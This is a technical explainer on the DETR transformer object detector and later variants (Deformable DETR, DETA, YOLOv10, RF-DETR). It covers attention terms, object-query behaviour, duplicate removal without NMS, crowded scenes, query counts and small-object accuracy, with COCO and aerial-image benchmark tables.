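In cross-attention, a decoder vector $c$ with its object query $o$ meets the encoder's output $f$ at some position with the position encoding $p$. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional DETR for Fast Training Convergence*, expand the dot product that determines the weight. Leaving out the learned matrices and the scaling, it is:

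$$(c + o)\cdot(f + p) = c\cdot f + c\cdot p + o\cdot f + o\cdot p$$

The term $o \cdot p$ does not depend on the image's content, so for images of the same size it gives each prediction the same preference for certain areas. In *DAB-DETR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) plotted this term for some of DETR's learned object queries and found that the preferences were not very useful. Some maps had two or more centres, and others covered areas too large or too small to help find an object.

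The term $c \cdot p$ can be more precise, because $c$ changes with the image and by the later layers can contain an estimate of where the object is. Meng and colleagues plotted the weights that result from $c \cdot p$ and $o \cdot p$ together. In a DETR trained for 500 epochs, different heads had high weights along different edges of the object's box. After only 50 epochs, the heads for the left and right edges had not learned this properly.

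They also removed $o$ and $p$ from the second decoder layer onwards, leaving only $c \cdot f$, and the AP of a 50-epoch model dropped from 34.9 to 34.0. So after the first layer, the decoder vectors and the encoder's output must already contain most of the position information the decoder needs. The object queries seem to matter mainly because they give each prediction a different starting point.

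Carion and colleagues plotted the decoder's cross-attention and found the high weights mostly at an object's extremities, such as the head and legs of an animal. They hypothesize that the encoder has already separated the objects, so the decoder needs only the extremities to work out the class and the borders. This makes sense for the box, since the extremities determine its four sides. For the class, however, Meng and colleagues found that one or more heads in their modified version of DETR concentrated on a small region inside the object. They suggest that this region alone might contain enough information to classify it.

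### Attention maps as explanations

Meta AI presented these maps as an advantage because they make it easy to see which parts of an image the network uses for a prediction. Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) tested a similar idea in *EIVE* by combining the cross-attention maps of DETR's six decoder layers into one map per detected object. On COCO, the highest point of the map was inside the object's annotated region in 85% of cases, compared with 60% for the best of five existing explanation methods.

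A map can highlight an object without explaining the prediction, however. In a second test, Xiang and colleagues deleted the image regions with the highest values first and measured how fast the confidence fell. The combined maps scored 0.73, where lower is better, and the other methods scored between 0.77 and 0.97, so the advantage was much smaller than in the first test. The tests also cover only objects that DETR had detected correctly, so they provide little evidence about whether the maps can explain its mistakes.

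### Six rounds of refinement

DETR's auxiliary losses train every decoder layer to produce usable predictions, so Carion and colleagues could measure AP after each one. AP rose at every layer, gaining 8.2 points between the first and the last, while AP50 gained 9.5. Some of this gain comes from removing duplicates, since running NMS on the first layer's output raised its AP. Because these figures compare layers within one model, a detector trained with only one decoder layer might do better than the first layer does here.

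After the last layer, two small networks turn each decoder vector into a prediction. A single linear layer with a softmax outputs the class probabilities, and a three-layer network outputs the four numbers of the box. For the example image, (0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2) means a box centred 640 pixels from the left and 400 from the top, 256 pixels wide and 160 high. Both networks process each of the 100 vectors separately with the same weights, so any coordination between predictions has to happen earlier, in the decoder's self-attention.

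### What each query specialises in

Since the object queries never change after training, each could come to represent a certain kind of object. To find out, Carion and colleagues plotted the centre of every box that each of 20 prediction slots, out of 100, produced on COCO's 5,000 validation images. Each slot holds the output for one object query. Each had several areas and box sizes that it predicted most often, and these differed between slots. Nearly all the slots also predicted large boxes that span the image, which are common in COCO.

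Most of the points in these plots must come from "no object" predictions, whose boxes the loss doesn't directly correct. The plots therefore show where a slot's boxes tend to land, not necessarily where it detects objects.

Others have described the same patterns as a weakness. In *Anchor DETR*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that each query is responsible for a very large area and has no clear physical meaning, which makes it hard to train. Anchor DETR's queries are encoded points in the image, and its predictions cluster around those points. *DECO* (2023), which replaces attention with convolutions, repeated the plots and found that the small boxes of a DETR slot are scattered with no spatial order, unlike those of DECO's slots.

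The slots do not seem to specialise by class. No COCO training image contains more than 13 giraffes, but when Carion and colleagues made an artificial image with 24, DETR found them all. At least 24 slots must therefore be able to output "giraffe". This test used only one image, but a related model showed a similar pattern. *YOLOPose V2* (2023) is a DETR-style network with 20 queries that estimates the position and orientation of known objects in space. Eighteen of its queries correlated only weakly with the object's class and more strongly with where the object appeared in the image.

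### Damaging a trained model

Carion and colleagues trained a new model for every test that removed a component. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) instead took a trained DETR and set up to half of one component's weights to zero, choosing the weights at random 100 times for each proportion tested. They measured the average GIoU between predicted and real boxes, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall to measure classification.

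- Damage to the encoder's self-attention had the largest effect. With half of the weights at zero, the average GIoU dropped by 39 points, from a baseline of 70, and F1 dropped by 29.
- Damage to the decoder's cross-attention lowered GIoU by 26 points, while F1 held steady until the highest level of damage.
- Damage to the object queries lowered GIoU by at most 9 points and F1 by about 5.
- Damage to the decoder's self-attention made almost no difference to the boxes and even improved classification slightly.

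The encoder looks far more important here than in the earlier test, where leaving it out reduced AP by only 3.9 points. The two results are compatible because a model trained without an encoder can learn to do some of the encoder's work in its other parts, while a finished model can't adapt and its decoder depends on the encoder's features.

The result for the decoder's self-attention needs more caution because the experiment can't show whether duplicate boxes increased. Hütten and colleagues conclude that a detector might do without some of this self-attention and run faster. But they computed their scores only after matching predictions to real objects with the Hungarian algorithm and discarding the unmatched ones, which removes extra boxes on an object that already has a match. Meng and colleagues describe removing such duplicates as the purpose of this self-attention.

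### Results on COCO

For their main comparison, Carion and colleagues strengthened Faster R-CNN so that the two detectors would compete on similar terms. They added the GIoU loss and the same random cropping of training images, and trained for about 109 epochs, which together raised its AP by one to two points. DETR still had a much longer schedule of 500 epochs. These are the results on the validation images with a ResNet-50 backbone:

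| Model | AP | AP50 | AP75 | AP_S | AP_M | AP_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with feature pyramid | 40.2 | 61.0 | 43.8 | 24.2 | 43.5 | 52.0 |
| The same, strengthened | 42.0 | 62.1 | 45.5 | 26.6 | 45.4 | 53.4 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 62.4 | 44.2 | 20.5 | 45.8 | 61.1 |
| DETR-DC5 | 43.3 | 63.1 | 45.9 | 22.5 | 47.3 | 61.1 |

DETR and the strengthened Faster R-CNN both reach 42.0 AP with about the same number of weights (41 and 42 million). DETR is 7.7 points better on large objects and 6.1 points worse on small ones. It is slightly ahead at the loose IoU threshold of 0.5 but behind at 0.75, so its boxes fit less exactly. DETR-DC5, a variant whose backbone produces a grid twice as fine in each direction, gains 2 points on small objects but is still 4.1 behind Faster R-CNN.

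The same pattern appears in other comparisons. With the deeper ResNet-101 backbone, DETR has an AP_L of 61.8 against 56.0 for the strengthened Faster R-CNN, but an AP_S of 21.9 against 27.2. The conference version of the paper, by Carion et al., adds a RetinaNet with the same improvements, which reaches an AP of 41.1, an AP_L of 53.6 and an AP_S of 25.6.

Carion and colleagues think DETR's lead on large objects comes from attention across the whole image. The encoder test supports this, since AP_L fell to 54.2 without the encoder, close to Faster R-CNN's 53.4. Results on small objects also got worse without the encoder, which suggests that it isn't the cause of DETR's poor performance on them.

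When "no object" is a slot's most probable answer, DETR still reports a detection for the COCO evaluation, using the most probable real class and that class's probability as the confidence. This raises AP by about 2 points compared with discarding the prediction. Most of these extra detections are wrong, but they rank so low that they do little harm to AP, and the few correct ones raise recall. In ordinary use, a confidence threshold would remove many of them.

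### Panoptic segmentation

Carion and colleagues also extended DETR to panoptic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to either a countable object, such as a car, or a background region, such as sky or grass. They trained DETR to draw boxes around both kinds, using the 80 object classes and 53 background classes of COCO's panoptic annotations, and then added a small network that outputs a mask for each box. This network computes attention between each decoder vector and the encoder's output, then combines the resulting maps with finer backbone features to produce a mask at a quarter of the image's resolution. Each pixel goes to the mask with the highest score, so the masks can't overlap. Panoptic quality (PQ), which runs from 0 to 100, combines how many regions a model finds with how well their outlines fit. With a ResNet-50 backbone, DETR scored 43.4 PQ, against 42.4 for a strengthened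 Panoptic FPN, a segmentation model based on the feature pyramid. DETR was ahead on background regions (36.3 against 32.3) but a point behind on countable objects. In the later panoptic models that *iFAN* (2026) evaluates, each query still gives probabilities for the classes and for "no object", but it outputs a mask instead of a box.

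## Duplicate boxes, crowds and the limit on the number of objects

DETR outputs one box per object without NMS, and two parts of its design could explain this. The one-to-one loss trains the model to label all but one of the predictions on an object as "no object", and the decoder's self-attention lets the predictions influence one another. Every model that Carion and colleagues trained had both parts, so separating their effects requires evidence from other detectors.

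### NMS after each decoder layer

Carion and colleagues measured where in the decoder the duplicates disappear by running standard NMS on the output of each of the six layers and comparing the AP with and without it. NMS raised AP after the first layer, which means that the layer had produced duplicates. The gain shrank in deeper layers, and after the last layers NMS lowered AP slightly because it deleted correct boxes.

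The first decoder layer is trained with the same one-to-one loss as the other five, so the loss alone did not stop it from producing duplicates. Carion and colleagues attribute the duplicates to self-attention having no effect until the second layer. This is plausible, but the later layers also attend to the image again and correct their boxes, which could help separate a good box from its near-copies.

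A more direct test is to remove the self-attention. *NMS Strikes Back* (Ouyang-Zhang, Cho and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a feed-forward network in every decoder layer of Deformable DETR, a successor to DETR whose attention samples a few learned points instead of the whole image. AP fell from 43.2 to 34.7. The damage test by Hütten and colleagues ignored duplicates, so it could not have shown this loss.

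### One-to-one training without a transformer

Most convolutional detectors have no self-attention among their predictions, so they can be used to test whether one-to-one training works without it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network*, started from FCOS, a single-stage detector that predicts boxes from grid positions without anchors, and removed one of its branches to simplify the comparison. With the usual one-to-many training, its AP was 40.5 with NMS and 12.1 without. They then trained it one-to-one, using only the grid position closest to each object's centre as a positive example. AP without NMS rose to 33.6, but adding NMS raised it to 37.2, so many duplicates remained.

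Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?*, traced the remaining duplicates to the matching cost. Older detectors choose their positive examples by location alone, while DETR's cost also includes the predicted class probability. They trained several detectors one-to-one, with and without a class term in the matching cost, and measured AP on COCO:

| Detector | Location only, no NMS | Location only, with NMS | Location and class, no NMS | Location and class, with NMS |
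|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 12.6 | 23.6 | 40.0 | 39.9 |
| Deformable DETR | 12.0 | 23.8 | 44.0 | 43.9 |
| RetinaNet | 33.6 | 36.8 | 36.0 | 36.2 |
| CenterNet | 23.4 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| FCOS | 34.9 | 37.7 | 35.9 | 36.1 |

CenterNet is another anchor-free convolutional detector. With the class term, NMS changes AP by at most 0.2 points in any of the five detectors. Sun and colleagues also computed the location cost from predicted boxes, as DETR does, instead of from fixed anchors or grid points. This further raised the AP of the three convolutional detectors without NMS, to 37.5, 34.9 and 38.9.

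The class term matters when two predictions cover the same object almost equally well. Suppose one box around a horse has a "horse" score of 0.9, and another fits very slightly better but has a score of 0.3. Matching by location alone picks the second. Training then lowers the first score and raises the second until they are close together, and no confidence threshold can keep one box and drop the other. With the class term, the first prediction gets the match, so its score goes up while the other's goes down. Sun and colleagues plotted the scores of trained detectors and found a clear gap between the highest and second-highest scores only when the matching cost included the class.

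Choosing training examples by location alone can also produce poor ones. The centre of a giraffe's box may lie on the background beside its neck, and labelling that spot "giraffe" gives the network a misleading example. Sun and colleagues also prove that one-to-one training with a class cost ends with a single positive prediction, but the proof covers only a simple linear classifier and leaves out the boxes.

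Removing the class term also hurts DETR much more than the convolutional detectors, as the table shows. This is probably because DETR's predicted boxes move during training, so an object's match can jump from one prediction to another, whereas a fixed anchor stays the best match throughout. Consistent with this, when Wang, Song and colleagues matched FCOS by the overlap of its predicted boxes alone, its AP without NMS was 11.8, close to DETR's 12.6.

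Their own rule scores each candidate by $p^{0.2} \times \text{IoU}^{0.8}$, where $p$ is its probability for the object's class. This brought AP to 38.0 without NMS and 38.6 with it. Convolution gives similar outputs for similar patterns, so neighbouring positions on one object tend to get similar scores. To separate these positions, Wang, Song and colleagues added a small module that finds the highest value among neighbouring positions and adjacent levels of the feature pyramid. The module helps the network single out the strongest candidate in each area, much as NMS does, but the network learns to use it during training. AP without NMS rose to 39.8, and an extra one-to-many loss during training raised it to 41.1, slightly above the 40.9 of the complete FCOS with NMS.

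The YOLO detectors, a widely used family of fast single-stage models, later adopted the same approach. In *YOLOv10*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the network two output heads, one trained one-to-many and the other one-to-one, and discarded the one-to-many head after training. Both heads rank candidates by the same combination of class score and IoU, so the one-to-one head's positive example is also the top-ranked positive for the one-to-many head. On YOLOv8-S, an earlier model without attention, AP was 44.9 with one-to-many training and NMS, 43.4 with one-to-one training alone, and 44.3 with both heads and no NMS. They also found that giving each object its top-ranked candidate worked as well as the Hungarian algorithm.

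In the final YOLOv10 models, one-to-many training with NMS is 1.0 point ahead of NMS-free detection in the smallest model, but the two are level in the largest. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited capacity of small models, whose features differ less between positions, which makes it harder to give two neighbours different scores. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, found a gap that shrinks less with model size, with the one-to-one head 0.8 points behind the NMS head in the smallest model and 0.6 behind in the largest. However, they compared two heads of one jointly trained network, while the YOLOv10 comparison is with models trained one-to-many in the original way.

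### A transformer that needs NMS

Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues tried the opposite combination, a detection transformer with one-to-many training. Their detector, DETA, has the same architecture as a two-stage Deformable DETR, in which the encoder proposes boxes and the highest-scoring ones become the object queries. During training, DETA assigns a query to an object when the IoU of its proposed box with the object is at least 0.6. Up to four queries can share an object, and NMS removes the duplicates at inference.

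With the same architecture and schedule, AP rose from 47.7 with one-to-one matching to 50.2. The new assignment with NMS accounted for 1.0 of these 2.5 points. The other 1.5 came from limiting each object to four queries, which stops large objects from taking most of the positive examples. On the original DETR architecture, the gain was 2.1 points, all from this limit.

DETA also does well without decoder self-attention. Replacing self-attention lowered Deformable DETR's AP by 8.5 points but changed DETA's only from 46.5 to 46.6. With one decoder layer instead of six, DETA lost 1.9 points and Deformable DETR lost 14.3. Evidently, much of what the decoder has to learn under one-to-one training is how to avoid duplicates, which NMS does in DETA. Both detectors still need cross-attention, and without it they fell below 10 AP.

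The one-to-one training rule therefore explains more of DETR's duplicate-free output than the transformer does. A convolutional detector can drop NMS if its training is one-to-one and the matching cost includes the class, while a transformer trained one-to-many needs NMS again. DETR applies the rule through self-attention, and a DETR-type decoder performs badly without it, but convolutional networks can compare neighbouring candidates in other ways. In direct comparisons on COCO, one-to-many training with NMS was usually as accurate as one-to-one training or slightly more accurate.

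### Crowded scenes

COCO is a mild test of NMS, because its objects seldom overlap enough for NMS to delete many correct boxes. CrowdHuman, a dataset of people in dense groups with about 15,000 training and 4,000 validation images, is much harder. Sun and colleagues ran NMS on CrowdHuman's annotated boxes, as if a detector had found every person perfectly, and only 95.0% of the people remained. They then compared ordinary versions of two convolutional detectors with versions trained one-to-one with a class cost:

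| Detector | AP50 | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, one-to-many, with NMS | 81.7 | 88.6 |
| RetinaNet, one-to-one, without NMS | 90.8 | 98.1 |
| RetinaNet, one-to-one, with NMS | 86.3 | 93.2 |
| FCOS, one-to-many, with NMS | 86.1 | 94.3 |
| FCOS, one-to-one, without NMS | 90.7 | 97.6 |
| FCOS, one-to-one, with NMS | 86.0 | 92.3 |

Running NMS on the one-to-one detectors lowered both measures by 4.5 to 5.3 points, which is strong evidence that NMS itself causes the loss here. The benchmark's miss rate, where lower is better, changed much less (for RetinaNet, it was 49.9 with NMS and 49.3 without). Miss rate mainly reflects confident detections, so most of the correct detections that NMS deleted probably had low scores. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for DETA, noting that an NMS threshold of 0.5 works on COCO but works poorly on CrowdHuman.

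The original DETR did poorly in crowds, although having no NMS should give it an advantage there. Wang, Song and colleagues found that it reached an AP50 of 72.8 and a recall of 82.7% on CrowdHuman after 300 epochs. FCOS with NMS reached 86.1 and 94.2% after 32 epochs, and their own NMS-free detector reached 89.1 and 96.5%. Any of DETR's coarse grid, slow training and fixed number of queries could have contributed, but the researchers did not test which of them did.

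### A hundred copies of one object

A detector with 100 object queries can't output more than 100 objects. To test DETR as it approaches this limit, Carion and colleagues repeated a square image of a single object on a 10 by 10 grid. They hid randomly chosen cells to vary the number of objects without changing their size, and counted the objects DETR missed. They repeated the test 100 times with different cells hidden, and did this for several classes.

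DETR found every copy when up to 50 were visible. Beyond that it missed more and more, and with all 100 visible it found only about 30 on average, fewer than the 50 it found when half of the grid was hidden. The results were similar across classes.

The number of queries can't be the whole explanation, since a detector limited only by its 100 queries would keep finding more objects until it reached 100. Carion and colleagues think the likely cause is that both the images and the required outputs are far from anything in the training data. Hardly any COCO image contains only a large number of objects of one class, and no training image has more than 63 objects, so at least 37 of the 100 queries should predict "no object" on each one. The researchers say the experiment can't separate the effect of the strange images from the effect of the unusual number of objects. They still conclude from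 the near-perfect results up to 50 copies that the queries have not simply memorised the positions and classes of COCO's objects.

The test is therefore weak evidence of how DETR would handle a real photograph of 100 people, who would differ in size and pose and partly hide one another.

### More queries

Later DETR-type detectors raised the number of queries, to 300 in Deformable DETR and 900 in DINO. Few COCO images contain enough objects to need that many. *DS-Det* (2025) reports that 55.9% of COCO's validation images contain one to five objects and only 65 images contain more than 30. Extra queries may help on COCO mainly because they make it more likely that one starts near each object.

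More queries also require more computation, because self-attention in the decoder computes a weight for every pair of queries. With 100 queries that is 10,000 weights per head in each layer, and with 900 it is 810,000. More queries don't always improve accuracy, either. *Ranking-based Adaptive Query Generation for DETRs in Crowded Pedestrian Detection* (2023) reports that the best number for detecting pedestrians was 500 when the queries were learned and fixed, as in DETR, but 200 when the encoder's proposals supplied them. Its guidelines say there should be at least as many queries as pedestrians, but the queries on any one person should not be so dense that they extract nearly identical features.

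It is hard to choose a single number of queries for aerial photographs. AI-TOD-v2, a dataset of 28,036 aerial images, averages about 25 objects per image, but some images have fewer than 10 and others more than 1,500. The objects are also tiny, averaging 12.7 pixels. *DQ-DETR* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by first estimating how crowded the image is. A small network sorts each image into one of four groups (up to 10 objects, 11 to 100, 101 to 500, or more), and the decoder then uses 300, 500, 900 or 1,500 queries, respectively. Huang and colleagues chose groups because they considered an exact count too hard to predict over such a wide range.

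DQ-DETR reports an AP of 30.2 on AI-TOD-v2, 16.6% higher than the previous best method. This gain can't be credited to the number of queries alone, because the model also uses its map of object density to improve the image features and the queries' starting positions.

### How many queries, or which ones?

*Dome-DETR* (2025) always keeps a core set of the highest-scoring proposals, filters the others with a predicted map of crowded areas, and then applies a form of NMS whose threshold depends on the density. This uses NMS again, but earlier in the detector, to reduce the number of queries instead of cleaning up the final boxes.

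Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Query as Budgeting for Tiny Object Detection*, took this procedure apart to find out whether it helps by changing how many queries the decoder gets or by choosing better ones. They took a trained Dome-DETR and replaced its selection with a plain list of the highest-scoring proposals, cut off at a fixed length. These are the AP scores on AI-TOD-v2:

| Queries | All test images | Images with up to 600 objects | Images with more than 600 objects |
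|---|---|---|---|
| Dome-DETR's own selection | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.9 |
| 600, fixed | 35.0 | 35.1 | 23.4 |
| 1,500, fixed | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.9 |

Only 26 of the 14,018 test images have more than 600 objects, with an average of about 950. A decoder with 600 queries can't detect every object in these images, however well the queries are selected. Raising the number of queries to 1,500 increases AP by 6.5 points on these images but only 0.1 points overall, so overall AP barely reflects the problem. Dome-DETR's own selection used about 1,326 queries on these images and did no better than the plain list of 1,500.

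In a separate test with another detector, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of queries the same but picked proposals that were more spread out across the image. AP did not change on AI-TOD-v2 or on VisDrone, a dataset of drone photographs. Both results suggest that the number of queries matters much more than selecting them carefully, at least once there are enough queries. However, the evidence from the most crowded images is limited because there are so few of them.

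Their own detector, BUTR, estimates the number of queries for each image from the encoder's confidence scores, without an extra network, and then takes that many of the highest-scoring proposals. It is designed to overestimate the number, because having too few queries does more harm than having too many. BUTR reached an AP of 35.7 on AI-TOD-v2 and 29.8 on VisDrone, compared with 35.1 and 29.3 for the Dome-DETR they had analysed. Another recent aerial detector, *LiG-DETR* (2026), also uses the encoder's scores, keeping the smallest number of proposals whose scores add up to a set share of the total. It therefore keeps more proposals when many have similar scores, as in a dense scene.

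Varying the number of queries from image to image improves accuracy little when a fixed number already covers nearly every image. On VisDrone, whose most crowded test image has 461 objects, Zhang and colleagues used 400 fixed queries and matched Dome-DETR's AP of 29.3. *LEVIRDet* (2026), which introduces a large collection of satellite and aerial images and a detector for it, also reports only slightly higher AP from a variable number of queries and cautions against treating the technique as a way to raise accuracy by itself.

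## Small objects and the cost of attention

DETR matched the strengthened Faster R-CNN overall but trailed it by 6.1 points on COCO's small objects. Most of this gap comes from the coarse grid that DETR takes from its backbone. A finer grid would help, but the computation needed for the encoder's attention rises steeply with the number of positions.

### Resolution and its price

A grid's stride is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions. DETR's stride is 32, so the largest objects that COCO classes as small cover only about one position, and an object of 16 by 16 pixels covers a quarter of one. The vector at each position also draws on pixels outside its own 32-by-32 block, which adds context but doesn't restore fine detail.

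For an image 800 pixels high and 1,280 wide, these are the alternatives:

| Stride | Grid | Positions | Pairs of positions | Positions covered by a 32 × 32 object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25 × 40 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 |
| 16 | 50 × 80 | 4,000 | 16 million | 4 |
| 8 | 100 × 160 | 16,000 | 256 million | 16 |

Halving the stride gives four times as many positions and, because each encoder head computes a weight for every pair of positions, sixteen times as many weights. At stride 8, the weights of one encoder layer with eight heads would take up about 8 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. The decoder's cross-attention is much less of a problem because its number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of positions. With 100 queries, it needs 1.6 million weights per head at stride 8.

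DETR-DC5 moves one step down this table, to stride 16. It removes the last downsampling step from the backbone and spreads out the convolution filters that follow, so they still cover the same area. According to Carion and colleagues, this multiplies the computation for the encoder's self-attention by 16 but only about doubles the total, from 86 to 187 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations per image). The total grows less because the whole encoder accounts for about 10 of the original 86. Speed fell from 28 to 12 images per second, and AP_S rose from 20.5 to 22.5. Going to stride 8 would multiply the already much larger attention computation by 16 again.

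Carion and colleagues also trained a Faster R-CNN on a dilated grid of this kind, without a feature pyramid. With the same training improvements as the strengthened Faster R-CNN, it reached an AP_S of 22.9, almost the same as DETR-DC5. The strengthened version, which has a feature pyramid, reached 26.6. This suggests that DETR's weakness on small objects came more from using a single coarse grid than from the transformer.

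### Small boxes in the loss

The box loss makes matters worse, because its L1 part ignores the size of the object. A sideways shift of 0.02 left the horse's box, with sides of 0.2, at an IoU of 0.82. The same shift leaves a box with sides of 0.02 only touching the true box, with an IoU of 0. The L1 part of the loss is the same in both cases, and only the GIoU part is larger for the small box.

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *DETR Doesn't Need Multi-Scale or Locality Design*, argue that large objects dominate a loss of this kind. They measured errors relative to the box from the previous decoder layer instead:

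$$t_x = \frac{g_x - p_x}{p_w}, \qquad t_w = \log\frac{g_w}{p_w}$$

Here $g$ is the real box, $p$ is the previous layer's box, and the subscripts stand for horizontal centre and width. The vertical centre and height work the same way. If the previous layer's box already has the right size, an error of 0.02 now counts as 0.1 for the larger box in the example and as 1 for the smaller one. Faster R-CNN's anchor corrections have the same form. In Lin, Yuan and colleagues' detector, this change raised AP from 48.7 to 50.9 and AP_S from 31.3 to 34.2. Large objects also benefited, with AP_L rising by 2.5 points.

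### Deformable attention

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, made finer grids affordable with a different kind of attention. In ordinary attention, a query collects information from every position. In deformable attention, it collects information from a few points around a reference point, and the network learns where those points should be. The calculation has four steps:

1. The query gets a reference point. In the encoder, where every position acts as a query, this is the position itself. In the decoder, a linear layer predicts it from the object query.
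2. Another linear layer turns the query's vector into offsets and weights. With eight heads and four points per head, that makes 32 two-dimensional offsets and 32 weights, or 96 numbers. A softmax makes the weights in each head add up to 1.
3. The layer adds each offset to the reference point and reads the features there. The resulting point usually lies between grid positions, so the layer mixes the four nearest vectors. For the point (10.3, 5.6), the vector at (10, 6) gets a share of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the other three share the rest.
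4. Each head adds up its sampled features, multiplied by their weights, and a learned matrix combines the heads.

As a formula:

$$\text{DeformAttn}(z_q, p_q, x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} W_m \left[ \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{mqk}\, W'_m\, x(p_q + \Delta p_{mqk}) \right]$$

Here $z_q$ is the query's vector, $p_q$ its reference point and $x$ the feature grid. $M$ is the number of heads and $K$ the number of points per head. $\Delta p_{mqk}$ and $A_{mqk}$ are the offset and weight of point $k$ in head $m$, and $W_m$ and $W'_m$ are learned matrices. The offsets and weights depend only on the query's vector, not on the features at the sampled points, so the formula has no keys or dot products.

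Zhu and colleagues apply deformable attention to four grids, with strides of 8, 16, 32 and 64. They express the reference point as a fraction of the image's width and height, so it can be located on every grid. Each attention head samples four points from each grid, and a learned vector for each grid marks which positions belong to it. Because the encoder exchanges information between the grids, Deformable DETR does not use a feature pyramid. Adding one left AP unchanged at 43.8.

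For an 800-by-1,280 image, the four grids have 21,260 positions in total. In ordinary self-attention, each head would compute 21,260 weights for every position, while in deformable attention it computes 16, about 1,300 times fewer. The encoder's computation also grows in proportion to the number of positions instead of its square, so doubling an image's width and height multiplies the computation by 4, compared with 16 for ordinary self-attention.

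### What Deformable DETR gained and gave up

Zhu and colleagues compared their detector with DETR-DC5 and Faster R-CNN on COCO's validation images, all with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Detector | Epochs | AP | AP_S | AP_L | Training (GPU hours) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with feature pyramid | 109 | 42.0 | 26.6 | 53.4 | 380 | 26 |
| DETR-DC5 | 500 | 43.3 | 22.5 | 61.1 | 7,000 | 12 |
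| DETR-DC5 | 50 | 35.3 | 15.2 | 53.6 | 700 | 12 |
| Deformable DETR | 50 | 43.8 | 26.4 | 58.0 | 325 | 19 |
| With box refinement | 50 | 45.4 | 26.8 | 61.7 | 325 | 19 |
| With box refinement and two stages | 50 | 46.2 | 28.8 | 61.7 | 340 | 19 |

Deformable DETR's AP_S is 3.9 points higher than that of the fully trained DETR-DC5 and almost equal to Faster R-CNN's, although it was trained for a tenth as many epochs as DETR-DC5. It also uses focal loss and 300 queries, but these explain little of the gain, because DETR-DC5 with both changes reached only 36.2 AP and 16.3 AP_S after 50 epochs.

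The finer grids improve small-object detection more than extra sampling points do. With one grid and one sampling point per head, AP_S was 21.2. Supplying several grids raised it to 24.1, and sampling four points instead of one raised it further to 24.8. Letting each query sample from all the grids instead of only one raised it to 26.4.

On large objects, basic Deformable DETR is 3.1 points behind the fully trained DETR-DC5. Attending to only a few points might be the reason, but this is hard to judge because their training lengths differ, and DETR-DC5 is the weaker one on large objects after 50 epochs. Box refinement recovers the loss. Each decoder layer corrects the box from the layer before, uses its centre as the new reference point and scales the offsets by its width and height, so the sampling points spread out in proportion to the box. Adding the two-stage design, which uses the encoder's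 best proposals as object queries, raised AP_S by another 2.0 points and left AP_L unchanged.

Lin, Yuan and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they compared both kinds of cross-attention in one detector. Attention to the whole image gave an AP_L of 65.5, against 63.3 for deformable attention, while AP_S was nearly the same (34.2 and 34.1). So collecting information from only a few points does seem to reduce accuracy on large objects. However, their whole-image attention was helped by an added term that steers each query towards its current box, and they varied only the decoder's cross-attention.

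### One coarse grid and a better backbone

Lin, Yuan and colleagues designed their detector to show that multi-scale grids are unnecessary. It has no separate encoder, and its backbone, a vision transformer called Swin, passes a single grid to the decoder. For each query and position, a small network converts the position's distances from two opposite corners of the query's current box into a number, which the decoder adds to the attention score before the softmax. Adding this number raised AP from 37.2 to 46.1.

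They then changed how the backbone was pretrained. Instead of learning to classify labelled photographs, it learned to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled ones, a method known as masked image modelling. The effect on AP_S depended heavily on the grid:

| Grids passed to the decoder | AP_S, ordinary pretraining | AP_S, masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Strides 8, 16 and 32 | 31.5 | 34.8 |
| Stride 16, enlarged from stride 32 | 30.4 | 34.2 |
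| Stride 32 | 26.9 | 33.5 |

Using three grids instead of only the coarsest one improved small-object results by 4.6 points with ordinary pretraining, but by 1.3 points with pretraining on masked images. A single vector for each 32-by-32 block can evidently hold much more information about small objects than the original DETR extracted.

The middle row suggests the same thing. The network makes this stride-16 grid by enlarging the stride-32 one, so the grid contains no new detail from the image, yet the model scored 3.5 points higher with it under ordinary pretraining. Stride 32 is presumably harder partly because the decoder has to separate several objects, or an object and its surroundings, that share one vector.

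Lin, Yuan and colleagues compared their single-grid detector with Cascade Mask R-CNN, a convolutional descendant of Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid, giving both the same backbone with masked-image pretraining. Their detector scored 53.8 overall, and Cascade Mask R-CNN scored 53.7. On small objects their detector was only 1.0 point behind, at 35.9 against 36.9, even though only Cascade Mask R-CNN also learned from object outlines.

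### The gap on COCO today

In recent real-time detectors, the order has reversed. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, measured several of them on COCO:

| Detector | Type | AP | AP_S | AP_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, medium | convolutional, with NMS | 48.3 | 29.1 | 66.3 |
| RT-DETR, ResNet-18 | transformer | 49.0 | 32.8 | 65.0 |
| D-FINE, medium | transformer | 55.0 | 37.6 | 71.7 |
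| RF-DETR, medium | transformer | 54.7 | 36.1 | 73.8 |
| RF-DETR, largest listed | transformer | 60.1 | 43.2 | 76.2 |

RT-DETR and YOLOv11 perform about equally well overall, but RT-DETR scores 3.7 points higher on small objects. YOLOv11 may be somewhat better than these results suggest, since Robinson and colleagues could not reproduce its published AP of 51.5 in the compressed 16-bit format they used for timing. RF-DETR also benefits from pretraining on Objects365, a larger detection dataset.

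Dividing AP_S by overall AP is a fairer test for a weakness specific to small objects. This ratio is 49% for the original DETR and 63% for the strengthened Faster R-CNN, while it is 66% for the medium RF-DETR and 60% for YOLOv11. So on COCO, detection transformers no longer have a particular problem with small objects, though every detector in the table still does much worse on small objects than on large ones.

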